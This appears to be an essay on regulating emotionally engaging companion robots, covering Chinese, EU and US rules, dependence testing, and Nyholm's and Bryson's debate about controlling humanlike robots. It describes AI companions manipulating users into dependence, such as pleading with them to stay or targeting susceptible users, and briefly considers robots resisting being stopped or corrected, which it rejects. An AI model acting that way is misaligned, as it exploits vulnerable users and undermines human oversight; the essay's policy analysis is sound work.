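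The authorities check compliance mainly through a safety assessment. A provider must file one with the provincial internet regulator before launching a service, after major technical changes, and on reaching a million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The regulator reviews the reports every year and can inspect the company. But Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence and covers it only indirectly, for instance through figures on how long people use the service. App stores must also check that a provider has filed its assessment, but this does little to cover robots sold with their software already installed, unless they need a phone app.

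The fines under China's Measures are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and at most about $30,000 where someone's life or health has been harmed. These sums would matter little to a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

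Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the central term, "emotional interaction", as too vague. They would ask whether the exchanges continue over time, whether the system adapts to a particular user, whether its emotional replies go beyond the task, and whether its main purpose is a relationship. They would also distinguish the company that deals with users from the one that supplies the underlying model. This distinction matters for robots because their makers often rent a language model from another firm. Under the proposal, the supplier would be responsible for harm to the robot's users only if it knew or should have known how the maker was using the model.

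### Chinese rules written for robots

Two newer Chinese documents deal with robots directly. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes science ministry guidance that robots should carry prominent markers showing what they are, and that people should be able to suspend, adjust or end their operation. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. The guidelines apply to robots of any shape, but Xinhua mentions no penalties or tests. Separate ethics review rules issued this spring have more force. Duan and colleagues expect that some companion robots will need approval from outside experts under these rules because they can strongly affect people's emotions.

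The industry ministry's plan would go furthest. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December the ministry announced a public consultation on a plan to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Under the plan, humanoids would continuously identify themselves as robots while switched on, get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a one-touch control that turns off their emotional mode. The standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid encouraging users to become emotionally dependent. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

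Stan (2026) writes in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the code would let investigators trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. They know what is technically possible, but they would also benefit from requirements that are easy to meet. According to AiSeek, development takes 18 months, so the standard is unlikely to be ready before mid-2028.

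An inspector could check most of these requirements on a single robot in an afternoon by switching it on, seeing whether it identifies itself, asking it for a hug and reading its code, but the ban on encouraging dependence is far harder to check. The standard would also miss many of the robots people are known to grow fond of, including LOVOT, Aibo and Paro, because they are not humanoid. Duan and colleagues suggest that people project more emotion onto systems with no body, because these leave more to the imagination, and that a body mainly adds physical danger and threats to privacy. They cite no experiments for this, but if they are right, a human shape is a poor guide to which products need a rule on dependence.

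### What an emotional mode switch would do

The standard would have to define which behaviours the switch turns off. This is simple for a robot with a separate program for smiling and frowning, but a generative robot also expresses emotion through its choice of words, its tone of voice and the timing of its pauses. If the switch only froze its face, the robot could still tell the widow that it had been lonely all afternoon.

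A laboratory could then test the switch by holding the same few hundred conversations with the robot in each mode. People who did not know which mode the robot was in would count how often it claimed to have feelings, expressed disappointment or asked the user to stay. The testers should also check that tablet reminders and fall alarms still work, that the robot does not object when someone uses the switch, and that an update or restart does not turn the emotional mode back on. The outline leaves open whether the provider could turn it back on remotely.

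The switch would help a user who finds her robot's sulking tiresome. It would help less with someone who has come to depend on the robot's affection, because she is least likely to want to use it, so the robot's default mode matters more for her. Someone who did use the switch after a year might feel that she had lost a companion, as some Replika users have felt, so a control that reduced the warmth gradually might be kinder than an on/off switch.

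### The European Union

The AI Act already bans some forms of manipulation by AI systems, including those in robots. Article 5 covers techniques that work below awareness, purposeful manipulation and deception, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In each case, the practice must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

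The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. It would probably cover a robot that frightened its owner into handing over her savings, but probably not one that looked hurt until she stayed another 20 minutes, although she might lose several friendships after a year of such evenings. A regulator would also have to show that the robot's behaviour had kept her at home, rather than a bad hip or a friend's death. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) criticises the Act for not being written with such relationships in mind. A separate article of the Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

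The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would fill part of this gap, but only for minors. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their systems could not reuse information from a child's earlier conversations except where safety required it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterwards. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law. Whether it would cover talking robots depends on whether the final definitions include chatbots built into devices.

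Roeingh objects that the proposal does not mention training, even though training can produce the behaviour it targets. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a provider that is responsible for its system's behaviour has to change the training if the training causes the problem. However, a regulator that could inspect what a system was tuned for would find the problem sooner. The limit on memory has weaker support, since memory had almost no effect in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, although that trial studied adults using a chatbot. Roeingh adds that a companion without memory could forget that a child had talked about suicide the night before, which explains the exception for safety.

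The Machinery Regulation, which will replace an older directive in January 2027, requires makers to reduce the risks of machines that share a space with people, including psychological stress from the interaction. Where relevant, a machine that acts with some autonomy should respond to people appropriately in words and gestures, and tell them clearly what it is about to do and why. Makers document how they meet these requirements before they sell the machine, and authorities can ask for the documents. The regulation does not address attachment or dependence, and a robot that users find hard to give up may cause them no stress. It also excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, which could exempt some home robots.

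### The United States

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and have safeguards against sexual material. The law does not forbid making adults dependent on a chatbot. People harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator.

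SB 243 has no general exemption for robots. As Dong and Wang explain, it excludes voice assistants in consumer devices only if they neither maintain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A smart speaker that gives the weather would normally be exempt, but the widow's robot would not. SB 867, a California bill introduced in January 2026, proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in companion chatbots.

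Other states are beginning to ban specific manipulative techniques. According to Just Security, laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 forbid using techniques such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment on minors. Auditors can check transcripts for these techniques much more easily than they can prove dependence, but providers can invent others that the laws don't list. Courts may cover some of what the statutes leave out. Duan and colleagues describe a Florida case in which a federal judge allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Such lawsuits can address harms that legislators didn't foresee, but only after someone has been harmed.

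### Voluntary standards

BS 8611 is a British guide, first published in 2016, to the ethical hazards of robots. It recommends that designers treat harms such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot much as they treat physical dangers, by identifying them, estimating the risk, reducing it and checking the result. It covers robots of every shape and could prompt a company to consider dependence before it has built anything. But the guide consists of recommendations, and a company's own risk assessment depends on the honesty of the people who write it. A care home could make the guide more effective by refusing to buy robots from makers who will not share their assessments.

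IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, accident investigators and courts. At one of the middle levels for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief explanation. A tester can check whether a robot gives an explanation, but it is harder to check whether a generative robot's explanation is true. If the robot asked a widow to stay, for example, the model might give a plausible reason unrelated to how the provider tuned it. Even a fully transparent robot could still make people dependent.

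### Testing for a harm that takes months

Several of these rules call for a provider to judge before launch whether a product will make people dependent. But dependence may appear only after months, and early signs can be misleading. The clingy robot in the earlier invented example would have passed a one-week trial, because the widow at first used it less than the pleasant one.

A longer trial would be more reliable, but it would need to be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of people become dependent on a plain version of a robot within six months and 5% on a warmer version. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a provider would need about 1,500 people in each group. The 3,000 robots required would equal about 14% of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted as shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. A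 robot start-up could not recruit that many people, although a chatbot company easily could. By the end of the trial, the provider might also have updated the language model several times, so the results would apply to a robot it no longer sold.

An auditor could test a robot's behaviour relatively cheaply by having actors or simulated users say goodbye to it 200 times in different ways and counting its appeals to stay, as De Freitas and colleagues did with apps. If the robot made none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%, which is at most about one appeal a month for someone who goes out twice a day. The test would take days and could be repeated after every update. It should include users who seem lonely or confused, because Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to treat only the most susceptible users badly. Even so, a clean result would show only that the robot avoids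 known tactics, and people might still become dependent on it simply because it is always patient.

Auditors could also examine what the provider tunes the model for. If engineers reward it for total minutes of conversation, auditors can see the risk without waiting six months. China bans services from making the replacement of social contact a goal, and compliance could be checked this way, although a company could pursue the same goal by tuning for a measure that looks harmless, such as customer satisfaction.

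Dong and Wang also propose that providers assess how vulnerable a user is before they can turn on a highly immersive feature, such as a customised romantic partner, much as a financial firm checks whether an investment suits a client. The provider would repeat the assessment if the user's behaviour changed, and could then limit or suspend the feature. Users could challenge the result and have a human review it. This would focus protection on the users who need it most, but the first assessment cannot detect dependence that the product has not yet caused. The provider would also learn which customers were vulnerable. Dong and Wang would forbid it to use this information commercially, but an outside body could hold the results instead.

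The most practical approach may be to release a robot in stages. A company could sell it first to a few hundred households that agreed to take part, set half of the robots at random to a plainer manner, and have independent researchers follow both groups for six months. A trial of this size could reveal large differences, though not small ones, before thousands more people were affected. The KIDS Act's exemption for small companies is worrying because some makers of companion robots are small, and if dependence takes months to develop, the evidence will come from monitoring after release.

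### Comfort for lonely people

Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, has talked to a smart speaker every day for two years. Her memory is poor, and the speaker answers her repeated questions without impatience. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Lu, 2026) quotes her as saying that she feels "much more at ease" with it, since her children cannot always be with her. Rules against dependence could take this comfort from people who have little else, and it is fair to ask whether a regulator has the right to judge Chen's attachment excessive.

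Defenders of the rules can reply that the duties apply to the product's design, not to anyone's feelings. Chen may be as fond of her speaker as she likes, but the company must not exploit her fondness, for example by having the speaker beg her not to hang up. This reply works well for the rules on leaving, disclosure and manipulation, which remove little that a lonely person would miss. If her speaker only answers questions, the Chinese Measures may not cover it, even though she regards it as a companion.

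Lu also mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that AI companions can ease loneliness but linked long use to more anxiety and depression. The study suggests that companions should be judged on more than whether they relieve loneliness. It does not show that Chen would be better off without her speaker, because the anxiety may have come before the long use.

The reply fails when a rule bans the companionship itself. China forbids providers to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and no redesign could make such a service lawful. The planned limit on "excessive" emotional companionship from humanoids could have a similar effect on adults if the final text restricts how much comfort a robot may give, not just how it gives it. Such a ban needs a separate defence. There is a reasonable one for children, who are still learning what to expect from other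 people and cannot easily judge what they gain and give up, but it is much weaker for a competent woman of 84.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) describes the two countries' approaches as based on different views of the user. American laws treat the relationship as the user's own choice and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's rules assume that users are vulnerable and try to protect their relationships with other people. The widow fits both descriptions, since she can decide whom to spend her evenings with but may still be unable to resist a robot that a company has tuned to keep her using it.

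A design duty can also work like a ban if companies cannot tell how to comply. When the Chinese Measures took effect, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas that users had created, about ten days after announcing it. Just Security describes people mourning companions modelled on dead relatives or partners, and some parents feeling relieved because their small children had used such companions heavily. The Measures had not ordered the shutdown, but the companies apparently found it safer to remove the personas than to prove that they did not induce dependence. Many smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to providers that took the rules less seriously. A robot maker facing the same uncertainty as these chatbot companies could remove its robots' personalities at similarly short notice.

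Clearer duties would make this less likely, and so would a transition period for people who already have a companion. The Measures require providers to give advance notice, where they can, before ending a service, but set no minimum notice period. They also give users the right to copy their chat records, so a bereaved man could keep his conversations with his companion but could not continue them after the service ended.

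## Whether complete control of humanlike robots is desirable

Nyholm argues that more human control is not always better when robots look and behave like people, contrary to the assumption behind rules that let people suspend, adjust or switch off a robot. Wanting complete control over a humanlike robot may be wrong because of what that wish represents, even if the robot has no mind. He calls this the "new control problem" to distinguish it from the older worry that people will lose control of powerful AI.

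### Nyholm's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. It is wrong in itself to want complete control over another mature person. Slavery is the extreme case.
2. A robot that looks and behaves like a person represents a person.
3. Wanting complete control over the robot therefore represents wanting complete control over a person.
4. Representing something so bad is ethically problematic, or at least in poor taste.

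Complete control here means having every aspect of control in full, in all circumstances. Nyholm's argument does not require the robot to feel anything. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds and does not claim that controlling them would wrong them. He compares such control to violence against a humanlike robot, which he thinks can glamorise violence against people even though it hurts nobody.

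The problem grows the more a robot resembles a human. When Elon Musk presented the humanoid Tesla Bot in 2021, he said that it would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. The design had no face and no clear personality, so people could easily treat it as a tool. Erica, a robot by the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, looks like a real woman, and Nyholm finds the wish to control such a robot completely much more troubling. He thinks the Tesla Bot did not need a human shape, since its purpose was to take over boring, repetitive work. The human form may be better justified in Kaspar, a robot used experimentally in therapy for autistic children.

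On his view, control over a machine can also be good in itself when it amounts to self-control. People admire self-control for its own sake, and a machine that pursues its user's goals can be an extension of her agency. Someone with weak hands who steers a robot arm towards a cup is, in effect, controlling her own reach. Ishiguro has also built a robotic copy of himself, and his control over it might count as self-control, unlike his control over Erica. Controlling a copy of another real person would be worse than controlling Erica. Most people would hate the idea of a stranger buying a copy of them and ordering it about.

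Nyholm extends the idea of self-control to organisations, which show a kind of collective self-control when they keep their AI systems in check. A provider that tightly controls thousands of companion robots is exercising self-control in this sense. But because the robots are in other people's homes, this control may also be a form of domination over the people who live with them, even if it looks like a virtue in the company.

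### Which step bears the weight

A published reply to Nyholm disputes both the word "complete" and the claim that controlling other people is wrong. Hardly anyone wants complete control, even over a person. A jealous husband may want to decide whom his wife meets, but not how she holds her spoon. People want considerable control, meaning control that is extensive and reliable enough for the situation. Such control over other people is often acceptable within the limits of a role, such as that of a parent, teacher, employer or army officer. An employer, for example, may check a worker's results but not interfere with her religion. If controlling a person is often acceptable, then representing such control is not automatically bad. Anyone who objects to it still has to explain why a robot's owner resembles a domineering partner more than a reasonable employer.

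Nyholm had already made an exception for children and limited his claim to mature people whom we should treat as equals. He later added that complete control by parents becomes more problematic as a child matures. This deals with parents but not with employers, whose workers are adults and equals. He could better answer the point about employers by noting that a worker can go home at night, refuse orders unrelated to the job, and resign. An owned robot can do none of these things, so its position looks more like a slave's than an employee's.

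He also accepts that complete control can be unsafe, citing computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that stops suddenly on a motorway because a passenger tells it to. That is a sound reason to limit control over some machines, but it applies equally to machines that look nothing like people.

The argument depends mostly on inferring what control of a robot represents from what the robot looks like. A puppeteer has complete control over a figure that represents a person, and a window dresser pulls the arms off mannequins, but nobody infers that they would like to do the same to people. What an act represents depends on its context, especially on what the person gets out of it. If a man buys a lifelike robot woman because it cannot refuse him, he is paying for the combination of likeness and obedience, and Nyholm's description fits him well. The widow who switches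 off an equally lifelike robot because she wants to sleep expresses nothing about how she would like to treat people.

People seem to see a robot as more than an appliance. *This robot stinks!* (2017) reports that people perceived more verbal mistreatment when the target was a robot than when it was a computer. But an insult has a meaning between people that pressing a button doesn't. The argument against complete control is therefore a good reason not to sell humanlike robots for the pleasure of commanding them, but only weak support for giving up the off switch.

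### Bryson's case for owned tools

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Joanna Bryson (2010) also advises against humanlike robots, but for different reasons. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function, and was astonished when well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. According to Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*, an earlier paper about this experience got little attention, so she chose a more provocative title for this one.

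She used "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not people you own. She holds that servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it is wrong to let people think their robots are persons. Humans design and sell robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so humans will own them and are responsible for what they do.

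Bryson thinks that forgetting this does harm in two main ways. People may give a machine the time and attention they would otherwise give each other, perhaps because a robot is less risky company, since its owner can delete an embarrassing evening from its memory. Organisations may also use machines to avoid responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday, where a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport. She accepts, however, that some isolated people could benefit from becoming emotionally engaged with a robot.

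Bryson's remedy is mostly a duty on makers to build robots to which their owners owe nothing. Robots should have mass-produced bodies and memories that are continuously backed up elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. They should not look human if that can be avoided, and owners should have access to their programming as well as their social side. Her slides for IJCAI's *Ethics panel* also present British principles from 2011 that describe robots as tools and humans as the responsible agents.

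The comparison with slavery has drawn strong criticism. *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada, 2020) argues that Bryson turns machines into a social underclass modelled on slavery and domestic service, and that ideologies of oppression can grow out of an innocent-sounding commitment to put humans first. Estrada cites Ruha Benjamin's discussion of a 1965 magazine article that promised readers they would have personal slaves again, this time robots. Benjamin remarks that the article's "we" plainly did not include descendants of the people Lincoln freed. The association between robots and slavery is older than that article. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) traces the word "robot" to a Czech word for forced labour, which Karel Čapek used in a 1920 play about artificial workers who come to want their freedom.

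Bryson has conceded part of this. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explains that she had assumed everybody agreed that humans cannot be slaves, so her earlier title would assert only that robots are not human. She later realized that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its history, and dropped the line from her talks. Her argument holds without the line because it needs only the claim that robots are tools. Estrada's wider objection to ranking humans above other agents is weaker when applied to a machine that has no interests to neglect, but he is right that the image of a household with slaves could appeal to people for bad reasons.

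A different weakness matters more for companion robots. Bryson suggests that people who dislike the idea of a servant could regard a robot as an extension of themselves, as long as all its goals come from them. This is close to Nyholm's idea of self-control. A generative robot on a subscription does not meet this condition, because the provider writes its standing instructions and may tune it to increase the time people spend using it. Although the robot is not a person, the widow would be wrong to think of it as simply her tool, because it also serves the provider's purposes.

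### Less control or less likeness

Nyholm describes a dilemma in which giving up control over humanlike robots may be unsafe, but keeping it represents something bad. We could build humanlike robots and loosen our control over them, or keep control and avoid making robots humanlike. Nyholm and Bryson both recommend the second option, though Nyholm allows exceptions where there is a very strong reason for the human form. He also suggests that people could control humanlike robots in a way that signals their distaste for controlling real people, but he does not say how this would work in practice.

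Loosening control could mean letting a robot refuse certain commands, such as an order to shout slurs or to take part in a simulated rape. This would reduce safety little, since a robot that can refuse such commands can still have a working off switch. Loosening control could also mean letting the robot resist being stopped or corrected, which would put people in real danger to avoid a symbolic wrong. The robot would not necessarily gain any freedom in either case. Somebody at the provider would decide what it refuses, so loosening the user's control would mostly give the provider more.

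Making robots less humanlike may protect people from their influence, but it also has drawbacks, because some social behaviour helps people use them. A maker following Nyholm's advice would also have to limit what a generative robot says about itself as well as how it looks. A plain box that talks about its hopes and says it missed its owner arguably represents a person more fully than a silent figure with a perfect face. Limiting both speech and appearance still seems the better choice for robots at home. Being able to stop a machine is certainly beneficial, while the symbolic harm depends on how and why people use it.

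The balance would change if robots had interests of their own. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* uses Nyholm's phrase for the separate case in which humanlike artificial agents are conscious and entitled to rights, and humans and machines have to exert a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. Nyholm considers such machines unrealistic. Bryson argues that nobody should build them, because their manufacturers would own them.

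### Whether commanding robots changes how people treat each other

Symbolism would matter much more if giving orders to humanlike robots made people treat one another worse. Apparently nobody has tested this directly by having people command such a robot for months and then observing how they treat others. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes the findings on whether people's treatment of machines carries over to other people as limited and sometimes indirect.

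The largest experiments used software partners and involved no commands. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, but it was always a program. Everyone then played ten rounds with a real person.

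People who believed they had played a bot cooperated less with the person they played next. In the second of the two experiments, their odds of cooperating were about a quarter lower, so someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would do so about 53% of the time. The effect was larger in the first experiment, but there the people who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real. People who had played a program that repaid each move in kind were also more cooperative afterwards than those whose partner had moved at random.

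Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) found something similar in two studies with 1,261 people, reported in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*. People who had done a creative task with an AI then rated another person's work more negatively than people who believed they had worked with a human. This held even when they thought the other person would never see the rating.

Both sets of experiments compared a machine with a human partner, and neither shows how people would have behaved after being alone. The machine may have made people colder, or the supposed human may have made them warmer. If the same holds for robots, a robot that replaces a neighbour's visit could do harm, while one used on an evening the person would otherwise have spent alone might not.

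These results also complicate the advice to avoid human likeness. Harrell and Traeger's two kinds of partner behaved identically, so the difference came from believing that the partner was a machine, and lower empathy towards the supposed bot explained part of it. A robot that is obviously a machine might therefore have a worse effect than one that seems human. Other experiments suggest the opposite. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes a series that links seeing social and emotional ability in a machine to a greater willingness to mistreat human employees. The proposed explanation is that people who see machines as closer to humans may come to see humans as more machinelike. In the first experiment, 195 people watched the humanoid robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Watching a video differs greatly from owning a robot, and the two lines of research leave it unclear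 whether more or less human likeness would be better for other people.

Research on abuse comes closer to the relationship between an owner and a robot. Strait and colleagues (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, found that people who tweeted abuse about robots were also more often abusive in their other tweets. They attributed this to differences in personality, and the correlation gives no reason to think that insulting robots made anyone nastier. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, describe an older study in which people insulted a chatbot far more often and more aggressively than people insult each other, apparently because they knew their words were harmless.

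Lima and Morisseau find little evidence that people carry such behaviour over to real life, and compare the worry to earlier fears about violent video games, which researchers have since largely reassessed. They also note that companies do not release their customers' conversations, so nobody knows how common the insults are. In Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, a researcher who has studied empathy towards robots also says it is still not known whether beating up robots makes people more violent.

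Rudeness to a humanlike robot may matter more for its effect on other people in the room than for its effect on the robot. Lima and Morisseau think that a private insult to a female-voiced assistant does little to reinforce a social norm, but that people who overhear it may take it as an acceptable way to talk about women. By the same reasoning, a child who hears adults bark orders at a robot with a woman's face could learn that this is an acceptable way to treat women, whatever the effect on the adults. Programming the robot to scold its owner may backfire, because people tend to resist being told how to behave.

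Amazon and Google have tried a gentler approach by adding optional features to their voice assistants that encourage children to say "please" and "thank you". A humanlike robot could do the same, which might be one practical way to show the distaste for control that Nyholm has in mind. The robot could reasonably wait for a "please" before fetching a toy, but it should always stop immediately when told to, even if the user doesn't say "please".
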